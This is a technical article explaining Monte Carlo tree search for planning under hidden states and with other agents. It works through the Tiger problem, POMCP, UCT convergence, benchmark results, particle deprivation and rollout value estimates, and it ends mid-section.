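# Monte Carlo tree search with hidden states and other agents: planning over beliefs and nested beliefs

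## Acting on beliefs in a world with other agents

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of planning algorithms that choose an action by simulating many possible futures. The simulations build a tree of actions and outcomes, and the algorithm sends most of its later simulations down the branches that have turned out well so far. The method became well known for playing Go, where both players see the whole board, but few situations outside board games are fully visible. A delivery robot may not know which of two identical corridors it is in, and a self-driving car can detect another car at a junction without knowing what its driver intends to do. An agent planning in these situations has to guess both the state of the world and what the other agents know and intend.

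Researchers have adapted tree search to handle hidden states and other agents. Their methods build on two models, one for a single agent that cannot see the state and one for several such agents.

### A hidden state and a belief about it

The standard model of one agent acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six components: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a set of observations $\Omega$, and three functions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when $a$ has led to $s'$.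 The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon) or without limit, with later rewards counting for less.

The agent never sees $s$. It has only its history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. It could react to the latest observation alone, but then it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It could also work out the most likely state and act as if that were the truth. That fails too, because an agent that is badly lost should perhaps stop and read a sign, and a single best guess carries no record of how lost the agent is. The POMDP solution is to keep a belief, a probability distribution over the states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

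$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, taking into account every state the world might have been in before. The factor in front weights this probability by how likely the observation is in the new state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four squares in a row, of which the third is a goal and the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three squares that look alike. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs should be 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10,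 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is fairly sure it is in the fourth square even though it has only seen squares that look alike.

A correctly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the current state, so the agent can discard the history and choose actions using only the belief. The agent evaluates actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. An action is worth taking if the rewards that follow, including those that better information makes possible, outweigh any immediate penalty.

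The usual small example is the Tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10 and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1. It then hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door otherwise. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game continues.

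Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a growl from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the observation matters:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

After another growl from the left, the belief is $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, roughly 5.7, and a growl from the right cancels it exactly. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

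| Lead of left growls over right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

At a belief of 0.85, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is but should still leave the doors shut. The expected reward for opening is $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, while the reward for listening again is $-1$. The two are equal at a belief of 0.9, and a second matching growl raises the belief above that.

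This comparison covers only one step, but the best action also depends on how many steps remain. An agent with one step left and a belief of 0.5 can do no better than listen, which earns a reward of −1 and gives it information it will never use. With three steps left, it can listen twice, then open a door if the growls agree or listen once more if they do not. The growls agree with probability 0.745, and the plan is worth about +2.7. A planner finds that value only if it looks far enough ahead to include opening the door after listening. For an unlimited horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues' solution amounts to listening until one side leads by two growls. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises to five. A lead of four would already put the belief at 0.92, but an agent with steps to spare does better to listen once more.

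### Several agents, each with its own observations

The model for several agents is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states with a starting distribution, and, for each agent, its own actions, observations and reward function. At every step all the agents act at once, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and of what each agent observes. Whether the agents cooperate or compete depends only on the reward functions. A POSG with one agent is a POMDP.

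Planners rarely need all these probabilities written out. *POSGGym* (Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, 2025), a software library of such games, assumes only a simulator, which is a program that takes a state and a joint action and samples the next state, the observations and the rewards. For large problems, a simulator is often practical to write even when the full probability tables are not.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the Tiger problem to two agents. Both agents face the same two doors, and each can open left, open right or listen. The rewards are as before, and each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the tiger's position. An agent that listens hears a growl, still 85% accurate, and one of three signals about what the other agent just did: a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence.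 The correct signal has probability 0.9 and each wrong one has probability 0.05. The two growls and three signals combine to make six possible observations. An agent that opens a door hears one of the six at random, so it learns nothing from what it hears.

The agents affect each other through the reset. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and what the other has learned from earlier growls becomes useless. As long as nobody opens a door, and both agents know this, each agent's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.85 to 0.97, as in the one-agent game.

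The planning problem in a POSG depends on whom the planner controls and who sees what. The easiest case to state is one planner controlling a whole team. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, assume that the agents share all their observations immediately, without noise or loss of reward. The team then has a single belief, and the problem reduces to a POMDP in which a central controller picks joint actions and receives joint observations. Two Tiger players under such a controller would hear two growls per step. If their errors were independent, one step of listening could take the common belief to 0.97. However, the controller has to consider nine joint actions and 36 joint observations, while each player alone has three actions and six observations.

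Members of a team often cannot talk that freely. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time whenever they exchange messages. A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) models such problems as a POSG in which all agents share one reward function but each must act on its own observations. A central planner may still work out the policies beforehand, but once the agents start, each chooses its actions using only its own observation history, so they have no common belief to plan from. If one Tiger player has heard a growl from the left and the other a growl from the right, their beliefs that the tiger is on the left are 0.85 and 0.15, and neither knows the other's belief. The policies must still coordinate the agents' actions, and Bernstein and colleagues give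 mathematical evidence that a Dec-POMDP is harder to solve than a POMDP.

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues solved a small case exactly. Two stations share a radio channel, and a message gets through only if one of them sends while the other stays silent. Each station has a buffer that holds one message, and after every step it receives only a noisy signal of whether a message got through. For four steps, starting with both buffers full, the best pair of policies earns an expected 3.89 messages out of a possible 4. The stations can do this without communicating with each other because the planner computed both policies together.

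No such arrangement is possible for an agent among others that it does not control. A car cannot rewrite the policy of the driver at the junction, and that driver need not share its goals. The planning agent, meaning the one whose action is being computed, must treat the others as part of what it does not know. The physical state is no longer enough to predict the next state, which also depends on what the others do. Their actions depend on their policies and on what they have seen. Schwartz and colleagues therefore define the planning agent's belief over the state, the other agents' policies, and the other agents' histories. In their driving example, the planning agent considers an aggressive policy and a cautious one. When the other car barely slows on entering the junction, the same Bayesian update that located the tiger moves probability toward the aggressive policy, and the planning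 agent can keep its distance.

A planning agent can leave out the others' policies and treat their actions as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi test this in the Tiger problem by supposing that each door opens with probability 0.1 at every step. If the agent is 97% sure the tiger is on the left and then hears a creak, the chance that a door really opened is about 0.70, given those rates and 90% accurate creaks. Before the agent counts the new growl, its belief has fallen from 0.97 to 0.64, and it has to start listening again.

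The arithmetic is correct, but the rate of 0.1 describes another player poorly. A sensible opponent almost never opens a door at the start and very probably opens one after two matching growls. A fixed noise rate cannot represent that difference, and an agent that relies on one cannot learn the other player's habits, however long they play. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) instead adds models of the other agents, including their beliefs, to the hidden state.

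### Computing only the next action

A planner can solve such a problem in advance or as it goes along. Solving it in advance, or offline, produces a complete policy, which gives an action for every belief the agent might hold. The agent can then act almost instantly by looking up the answer. This approach is difficult because there are so many contingencies to plan for. In the two-agent Tiger problem, a three-step plan for one player must specify a first action, an action for each of the six possible observations, and an action for each of the 36 pairs of observations that can follow. That is 43 choices among three actions, so there are $3^{43}$ possible plans, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Exact methods discard most of these without examining them one by one, but as *DESPOT* (2016) notes, offline algorithms still struggle with very large POMDPs because they must plan for all beliefs.

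Online planning computes an action for the current belief only. The agent carries out that action, receives an observation, updates its belief and plans again. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey, gives the main reason why this scales better than computing a full policy: the planner only has to consider beliefs reachable from the current one. However, the agent must do this computation between actions. A robot may have only a second to plan, and a short local search can lead it into detours that a full policy would have avoided.

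Reachable beliefs still multiply quickly. With three actions and six observations, each step of lookahead in the Tiger problem multiplies the number of branches by 18. Five steps make about 1.9 million sequences, and ten make more than three trillion. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) calls this exponential growth a major challenge for online tree-search planners and credits sampling with most of the recent progress on large problems. A sampling planner tries only some of the branches and uses the results to decide where to search next.

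### Tree search when the state is visible

Monte Carlo tree search does this, and it is easiest to follow where nothing is hidden. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006), which introduced the most widely used version of the method, includes a test problem in which a sailing boat must cross a grid at the lowest total cost while the wind shifts. The boat can move to any of seven neighbouring squares, and the cost of each move depends on its angle to the wind. The root of the tree represents the current situation. The planner repeats four steps for as long as it has time.

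1. Selection. Starting from the root, the planner chooses an action by a rule that weighs past results against curiosity, samples the next state from the simulator, and continues in this way until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds a new node there, for a situation that the tree does not yet contain.
3. Simulation. It estimates how good the new situation is, usually by a rollout: a simple policy, perhaps one that steers at random, plays on from the new node to the end or to a fixed depth.
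4. Backpropagation. It passes the total reward back up the path, adding one to the visit count of every node and action along it and adjusting their average values.

When time runs out, the planner takes the action at the root with the best average or the most visits. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of versions that use neural networks, calls the third step "evaluation" because a trained network often supplies the estimate instead of a rollout.

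The selection rule does most of the work. Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, one machine for each action. A gambler in front of such a row must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that may have been unlucky. Their algorithm, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the action with the largest value of

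$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average total reward that has followed action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the planner has tried $a$ there, and $c$ sets how much the planner explores. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and the planner has visited a node 100 times. One action averages 0.6 over 80 tries and another averages 0.5 over 20. Their scores are 0.94 and 1.18, so the planner tries the second action next, despite its lower average. The second action's exploration bonus shrinks as the planner tries it more, and if its average stays at 0.5, the planner returns to the first.

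The exploration constant $c$ has to match the scale of the rewards. In the Tiger problem the rewards span 110 points, and even a well-informed agent sometimes opens the tiger's door. If that happens the first time the planner simulates opening the right door, the action's average reward is −100. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, the exploration bonus would need an astronomical number of visits to make up the difference, so in practice the planner would never try that door again. With a constant about a hundred times larger, it tries the door again after a handful of visits.

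Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that the probability of UCT choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the proof is incomplete. It uses results about slot machines whose payouts are independent of one another, but the payouts at a node in the tree depend on choices further down, which keep changing as the search learns. Shah and colleagues recovered the convergence result by replacing the logarithmic bonus with one that grows faster, in proportion to $N(s)^{1/4}/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. Their proof covers problems in which actions have predictable effects, and according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later work has extended it to problems with random effects. The gap has had little effect on practice. Planners for hidden states still usually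 use the logarithmic formula, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero had already used a different, non-logarithmic bonus.

All four steps require the planner to put the true state at the root. In the Tiger problem it cannot, and guessing the state does not work either. If the search starts from a state with the tiger on the left, and the tree treats that state as visible, opening the right door gives a reward of +10 in every simulation. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals nothing new, so the search never recommends it. POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), which *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes as widely adopted, avoids this problem by building its tree over histories instead of states.

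## Building the search tree on histories

A belief contains everything the history reveals about the current state, so UCT could be applied to a hidden state by putting a belief at every node of the tree. POMCP, introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010), avoids this because it would take too much computation. Whenever a simulation reached a new node, the planner would have to apply Bayes' rule over all the states, which can take time proportional to the square of their number. One of the paper's test problems has about 7.4 million states, so a single update could take about $5 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications, and a search needs thousands of updates. The planner would also need the complete model rather than just a simulator, as *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) points out.

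A variant that needs less computation approximates the belief at each node with a set of particles, each a sampled guess at the hidden state. According to *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), this still takes one simulator call per particle at every node, while simulating a single state takes one call.

In POMCP, each node stands for a history. The root is the agent's history so far, $h$. The branch for action $a$ is $ha$, and the node reached after observation $o$ is $hao$. To create a new node, the planner appends an action and an observation to the history, without computing any probabilities.

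Building the tree on histories duplicates some work. In the one-player Tiger problem, a growl from the left and a growl from the right cancel, so a tree of beliefs could treat hearing them in either order as the same situation. A tree of histories keeps a separate node for each order and has to estimate the value of each from separate simulations.

### One simulation, step by step

Each node stores a visit count $N(h)$, an average return and a set of particles $B(h)$. The planner also keeps a count $N(ha)$ and an average return $V(ha)$ for every action at the node. The planner repeats the following procedure until its time runs out.

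1. Draw a state $s$ from the belief at the root.
2. If the current history $h$ is in the tree, choose the action with the largest value of
$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$
where any action that the planner has not yet tried at $h$ comes before all the others.
3. Give $s$ and $a$ to the simulator, which returns a next state $s'$, an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. Continue from step 2 with $s'$ as the state and $hao$ as the history.
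4. If the current history is not in the tree, add one node for it and estimate its value by a rollout.
5. Go back up the path. If $R'$ is the return from the following step onward, the return at $h$ is $R = r + \gamma R'$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Add one to $N(h)$ and $N(ha)$, add $s$ to $B(h)$, and move the average toward the new result:
$$V(ha) \leftarrow V(ha) + \frac{R - V(ha)}{N(ha)}$$

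A simulation stops once discounting makes further rewards negligible. Silver and Veness stopped when rewards were discounted to 1% of their original value, which takes about 90 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$. When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root, ignoring the exploration bonus.

The planner draws a hidden state only in step 1, which is called root sampling, and the simulator then updates this state as the simulation proceeds. The state determines what happens in the simulation, but the rule in step 2 uses only the history, so the planner cannot base its actions on information the agent lacks. About half the simulations that open the right door at the start have the tiger behind it, so the average immediate reward settles near the correct −45.

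Root sampling also lets the planner estimate the value of listening. Most simulations that start with the tiger on the left produce a growl from the left and reach the same node. Opening the right door at that node usually gives a reward of +10, and the planner passes this value back to the decision to listen.

### Eight simulations of the Tiger problem

Suppose an agent in the two-player Tiger problem has heard nothing yet and has three steps left. It assumes the other player acts at random, listening with probability 0.8 and opening each door with probability 0.1, as in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's noise model. The simulator draws that action along with everything else, so the other player adds only observations to the tree. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses no discount, an exploration constant $c$ of 100, and a rollout policy that always listens. The table shows one possible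 run. The last three columns give the number of tries and the average return for each action at the root.

| Simulation | Tiger at the start | Actions in the tree | What happens | Return | Listen | Open left | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | listen | growl left, silence | −3 | 1, −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | open left | prize | +8 | 1, −3 | 1, +8 | 0 |
| 3 | right | open right | tiger | −102 | 1, −3 | 1, +8 | 1, −102 |
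| 4 | left | open left | tiger | −102 | 1, −3 | 2, −47 | 1, −102 |
| 5 | left | listen, open right | growl left, silence, then prize | +8 | 2, +2.5 | 2, −47 | 1, −102 |
| 6 | right | listen | the other player opens a door; growl left, creak right | −3 | 3, +0.7 | 2, −47 | 1, −102 |
| 7 | right | listen, listen | misleading growl left, silence | −3 | 4, −0.25 | 2, −47 | 1, −102 |
| 8 | left | listen, open left | growl left, silence, then tiger | −102 | 5, −20.6 | 2, −47 | 1, −102 |

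The planner tries each action once in the first three simulations. In the first, listening gives a reward of −1 and leads to a history that is not yet in the tree, so the planner adds a node for it. It then listens twice more in the rollout, for a total of −3. In the second, the prize gives a reward of 10 and listening for the two remaining steps gives −2, for a total of 8.

Before the fourth simulation, the root has three visits and each action has an exploration bonus of $100\sqrt{\ln 3} \approx 104.8$. The scores are 101.8 for listening, 112.8 for opening the left door and 2.8 for opening the right door. The planner opens the left door again because its one earlier try was lucky. This time the sampled state has the tiger behind that door, and the average for opening it falls from +8 to −47. Listening now has the highest score at 114.7, compared with 36.3 for the left door and 15.7 for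 the right.

Simulation 5 is the first to reach a node that already exists, the one for listening and then hearing a growl from the left and no creak. None of the actions there has been tried, so the planner picks one of them, in this case opening the right door. In simulation 6, the other player opens the right door and the tiger moves to a random side, here the left. The agent hears a growl and a creak, a combination that needs a new node. Simulations in which a door opened reach the creak nodes more often, and the tiger's position in them has been reshuffled, so the planner never has to calculate how much a creak should weaken the agent's confidence.

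The last simulation cuts the lead of listening over opening the left door from about 47 points to about 26. The average for listening falls to −20.6 because the planner tried a bad action one step later, which is not evidence about whether listening was wise. At the given rates, listening and then acting as well as possible is worth about +1.1, and opening either door is worth −47. As the search continues, the planner opens the tiger's door less often after hearing a growl from that side, and the average for listening rises toward its true value. Until then, the average for an action also includes losses from exploring bad actions after it.

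Simulations 1, 5, 7 and 8 reached the node for a growl from the left and silence. The tiger was on the left in three of the four, so these simulations give a probability of 0.75 that it is on the left. Bayes' rule gives 0.85. The planner gets its rough estimate without applying the rule, and more simulations would bring the estimate closer to 0.85.

### From the search to the next belief

The agent now listens in the real game. If it hears a growl from the left and silence, the node for that history becomes the new root. The planner keeps the subtree below it, with its counts and averages, and deletes the rest of the tree because those histories can no longer happen. The particles at the new root become the agent's new belief, so the same simulations are used both to choose the action and to update the belief.

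If the agent instead hears a growl from the right and silence, the eight simulations don't help, since none of them produced that observation. The planner can still build a belief by rejection sampling, which Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe as a standard approach. It draws a particle from the old belief and simulates the action the agent took. It keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one, and repeats the process until it has $K$ particles.

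Rejection sampling approximates the Bayesian update without computing it explicitly. States that make the real observation more likely pass the test more often and leave more copies, so the proportions approach the exact belief as $K$ grows. The less likely the observation, the more draws the planner needs. A growl from the right with silence has probability 0.365 here, so the planner needs fewer than three draws on average for each particle it keeps. A growl from the left with a creak from the left has probability 0.0675 and takes about 15. If a sensor returns a precise real number, a simulated observation will almost never match the real one exactly, so planners for such sensors need a different update.

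### What the convergence result promises

Silver and Veness proved that the search finds the best action in the limit. Their argument replaces the POMDP with a fully visible problem whose states are histories. If $b_h$ is the correct belief after history $h$, then taking action $a$ leads to history $hao$ with probability

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{s'} b_h(s)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)$$

The reward is the average of $R(s,a)$ under the same belief. Every policy has the same value in this problem as in the original POMDP, and UCT works for fully observable problems. We still need to show that POMCP's simulations, which each track a single state, produce histories with these probabilities.

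The simulated states that reach a node follow the belief at that node because the planner chooses actions without regard to the hidden state. Suppose that among the simulations arriving at $h$, the share in each state $s$ is $b_h(s)$. After action $a$, the share that moves to $s'$ and produces $o$ is $\sum_s b_h(s)T(s,a,s')O(s',a,o)$. Dividing by the total share that produces $o$ applies Bayes' rule and gives the mix of states at the next node. If the mix is right at the root, it is therefore right in expectation at every node below, though any particular node may have received only a handful of states.

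The theorem states that for a suitable $c$, the estimated value of every history in the tree converges in probability to its optimal value, and that the bias shrinks in proportion to $\ln N(h)/N(h)$. It assumes a finite horizon, though Silver and Veness say that the result extends to an infinite one. It also assumes that the belief at the root is exactly right, so strictly it covers PO-UCT, their version of the algorithm that updates the root belief by Bayes' rule, and not POMCP, which approximates that belief with particles. The proof relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT, so it also has the gap that Shah and colleagues later found in that analysis.

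The simulator also has to be accurate. If it models the other Tiger player as opening doors at random when that player does not, more simulations only make the agent more confident in a plan for the wrong opponent.

The theorem also doesn't specify how many simulations are enough. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) noted that UCT's bonus may understate the true uncertainty, because the rewards inside a tree shift as the search progresses. They constructed a problem that exploits this weakness, in which an agent walks along a chain of $D$ steps and can leave at any point. Leaving at once gives a reward of $1 - 1/D$, and each further step lowers the reward by $1/D$, but walking to the end gives a reward of 1. Until the search reaches the end, the rewards it finds fall with each step, which suggests that going further is a mistake.

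*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repairs an oversight in the original proof and calculates how many simulations UCT needs to reach the end of the chain. For a chain of 16 steps, it needs at least $e^{e^{25}}$, a number with about 31 billion digits, whereas trying every sequence of 16 choices would take 65,536.

*DESPOT* turned this into a small POMDP called Bridge Crossing. A person starts at one end of a dark bridge with ten positions and knows the starting position only to within one. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, and calling for rescue subtracts 20 plus the distance from the start. The best plan is to keep walking, which scores −7.40 on average. Three other planners found it, but POMCP scored −20.00. In its rollouts, the person called for rescue immediately, and since a call loses fewer points near the start, turning back to call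 had a better average score than walking on. Raising the exploration constant helped only a little.

The chain and the bridge are artificial, but a milder form of the problem is common. *POrTAL* (2025), which presents a planner for robots, notes that when a task takes many steps and gives a reward only at the end, few rollouts receive any reward. Until one does, the averages don't show which actions are better.

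### The original experiments and later results

In 2010 the practical results attracted more attention than the theorem. Silver and Veness tested POMCP on RockSample, a standard problem about a Mars rover, and on two much larger problems of their own. They compared it with a baseline that used rollouts without a tree, simulating each available action equally often and then choosing the one with the highest average return.

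In RockSample($n$, $k$), the rover moves on an $n \times n$ grid with $k$ rocks, each either valuable or worthless. It can check a rock from a distance, but the reading is less reliable the farther away the rock is. Sampling a valuable rock earns 10 points, sampling a worthless one loses 10, and the rover finishes by driving off the eastern edge. The planners in the table had one second per action, except SARSOP, which computed a complete policy beforehand in about 1,000 seconds. Silver and Veness gave POMCP and the rollouts some hints about sensible actions, such as sampling rocks with mostly good readings.

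| Planner | RockSample(7, 8) | RockSample(11, 11) | RockSample(15, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 12,544 | 247,808 | 7,372,800 |
| Rollouts without a tree (2010) | 9.46 | 8.70 | 7.56 |
| POMCP (2010) | 20.71 | 20.01 | 15.32 |
| SARSOP, offline (2010) | 21.39 | 21.56 | could not run |
| POMCP, run again (2016) | 16.80 | 18.10 | 12.23 |
| DESPOT (2016) | 20.93 | 21.75 | 18.64 |

Tree search scored roughly twice as high as plain rollouts. On the two smaller versions POMCP came close to SARSOP, and with four seconds per action it matched SARSOP on RockSample(11, 11). SARSOP had the advantage of a description that separated the problem into independent parts, while POMCP had only a simulator. On the largest version POMCP had no serious competitor in 2010.

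Battleship has about $10^{18}$ states. The agent fires at a 10 × 10 grid and learns only whether each shot has hit a ship. On average, POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner than random firing, and more than 25 moves sooner than random firing that skips squares where no ship can be, a strategy many people use. However, the search tree contributed little, since plain rollouts did almost as well. Silver and Veness attribute this to shots differing only slightly in value while the outcomes of games vary a great deal.

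The third problem is the video game Pac-Man with most of the maze hidden. The agent eats pellets while four ghosts roam, and it receives only ten yes-or-no signals, such as whether a ghost is in view to the north or whether food is nearby. The problem has about $10^{56}$ states. With hints about sensible moves, POMCP scored over 300 points and plain rollouts scored 230. Without hints, the scores were 260 and 130, so the tree mattered more when the rollouts were poor. In both Battleship and Pac-Man, POMCP searched for at most a few seconds per move. No general planner had handled problems this large before.

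Other planners have since exceeded these scores. DESPOT, the algorithm from the paper that introduced Bridge Crossing, searches a fixed set of sampled futures. With one second per action for each planner, it beat POMCP on all three RockSample problems, and it scored 318 to POMCP's 294 on Pac-Man. POMCP did worse on RockSample in these runs than it had in 2010, perhaps because of differences in settings and hardware, so the fairest comparison is between the two 2016 rows.

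More recent planners train neural networks before the search begins. One of them, *BetaZero* (2023), scored 20.15 on RockSample(15, 15) and 13.09 on a version with 20 rocks. The same paper also tested POMCPOW, a descendant of POMCP for large observation spaces, with up to ten million simulations. Its score levelled off, so extra search time could not replace the training. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer trained planner, BETS, with several others using equal numbers of simulations. On RockSample(20, 20), BETS scored 14.97, BetaZero 11.30 and POMCPOW 4.33. On the large Pac-Man maze, BETS scored 79 and POMCPOW 40. These Pac-Man scores are discounted and include a bonus for clearing the maze, so they are not comparable with the totals from 2010.

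POMCP's simulations are hard to run in parallel because each one uses counts that the others are changing. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) drops the UCT rule and draws actions at random from a policy that the search gradually improves. This lets a graphics processor run up to 60,000 simulations at once without coordinating them. The planner found near-optimal solutions at least 20 times as efficiently as HyP-DESPOT, an earlier parallel planner.

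### When the true state is missing from the particles

POMCP represents its belief as a set of particles, so any state not among them has probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities by likelihoods, so that probability stays zero whatever the agent observes. A longer search cannot fix this problem, which is called particle deprivation.

The one-player Tiger problem shows how this can happen. After two growls from the left, the correct belief that the tiger is on the left is about 0.97. If the planner represents this belief with ten particles, there is a 74% chance that all ten have the tiger on the left. With 100 particles the chance is about 5%, but it rises to 58% after a third matching growl. Suppose all the particles have the tiger on the left, but it is on the right and the next five growls come from there. After each growl, rejection sampling draws from these particles,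 keeps the 15% or so that produce a growl from the right by mistake, and ends up with a full set that still has the tiger on the left. The agent is then certain that the tiger is on the left and opens the right door.

The two-player version recovers more easily, because the simulator sometimes has the other player open a door, which moves the tiger and can bring the lost state back. Deprivation is permanent when the hidden fact, such as the position of a ship or the quality of a rock, never changes. The same is true of another agent's fixed policy. If no particle contains the policy that the agent is following, nothing the agent does can bring it back.

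The problem gets worse as more facts are hidden and as the history grows. With 20 rocks there are $2^{20}$ possible combinations, or about a million, and Solinas and colleagues gave each planner 256 particles. They note that resampling copies some particles and drops others but never introduces a new state. The rover's moves in RockSample have no random effects, so the copies stay identical and the set shrinks to a few distinct combinations. The researchers attribute most of BetaZero's shortfall on RockSample to its particles. If the collapse is prevented only by adding particles, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables.

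Sometimes the failure is obvious because no particle can explain what the agent has just observed. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), a study of planning with missing data, used POMCP as a baseline with 1,000 simulations per action. To keep POMCP competitive, the experimenters had to give it the true belief whenever an unseen observation made its own belief collapse, which nobody can do outside an experiment. The failure in the Tiger example is more dangerous because the planner still has a full set of particles and no sign that they are wrong.

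The usual fix is to add new particles. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes adding particles that match the current actions and observations. Silver and Veness did this in both of their large problems, adding one new particle for every 16 simulations. They made each new particle by changing an existing one. In Battleship they swapped two ships of different sizes, replaced a large ship with two smaller ones, or moved up to four ships, and kept the result if it was a legal arrangement. In Pac-Man they moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the result if it agreed with the latest observation.

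Injection brings lost states back, but the resulting set is no longer a sample from the correct belief. A ghost's new position may agree with the agent's current observation and contradict the one from three steps ago. Whoever writes the rules for changing particles also has to know which facts are likely to go missing. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) uses a language model for this instead. Its planner checks how well the current particles explain the latest observation, and when their total weight falls below a threshold such as 0.3, it uses the model to generate new guesses.

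BETS compresses each belief into a list of numbers, from which a trained network generates new particles at every update instead of copying old ones, so that small losses do not build up over an episode. The network must be trained for each problem on a simulator that reveals the true hidden state. Even then, one sharply informative observation can eliminate most of the states that the belief should contain, and if the belief is far from those used in training, the planner may not recover.

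## Estimating value at the edge of the tree: rollouts and learned values

Nearly every simulation in POMCP ends with a rollout from a history not yet in the tree. On average, a rollout gives the value of following the rollout policy, which can be far below the value of acting well. Early in a search, most of the value estimates in the tree come from rollouts, so a poor rollout policy can misdirect the search for a long time.

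### What a random rollout measures

Suppose that rollouts in the Tiger problem choose among listening and the two doors with equal probability. If the agent believes with probability $b$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the left door has an expected reward of $10 - 110b$ and opening the right door has one of $110b - 100$. The two add up to −90 for every $b$, so the average reward per step is

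$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-45) \approx -30.3$$

whatever the agent believes. A history with four growls from the left gets the same estimate as an empty one. The agent knows much more after the four growls, but a random policy makes no use of that knowledge, so the rollout gives it no value.

With three steps left, one listen followed by random play is worth −61.7, and opening a door followed by random play is worth −105.7. The true values are +2.7 and −47. Listening still has the higher estimate, but only because its immediate reward is higher, which is all the planner is really comparing. This leads to mistakes when hearing is only 65% accurate. After a lead of four growls, the expected immediate reward is +1.5 for opening the door and −1 for listening, so the planner opens the door, although the best policy waits for a fifth growl.

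The error gets much worse if the agent can also walk away, which ends the game with a reward of 0, and the rollouts choose among all four actions. Listening then appears to be worth about −41, so the planner walks away. Listening is actually worth about +3, because the agent can listen twice and then open a door if the growls agree. The planner's estimate reflects this only when the tree includes the histories with two growls and the planner has tried the doors there often enough to favor the right one.

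*Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* describes exactly which policy the averages in a search tree measure. With histories in place of states, that 2019 paper's formula is

$$\mathcal{M}(h,a) = \begin{cases} N(ha)/N(h) & \text{if } h \text{ is in the tree} \\ \rho(h,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

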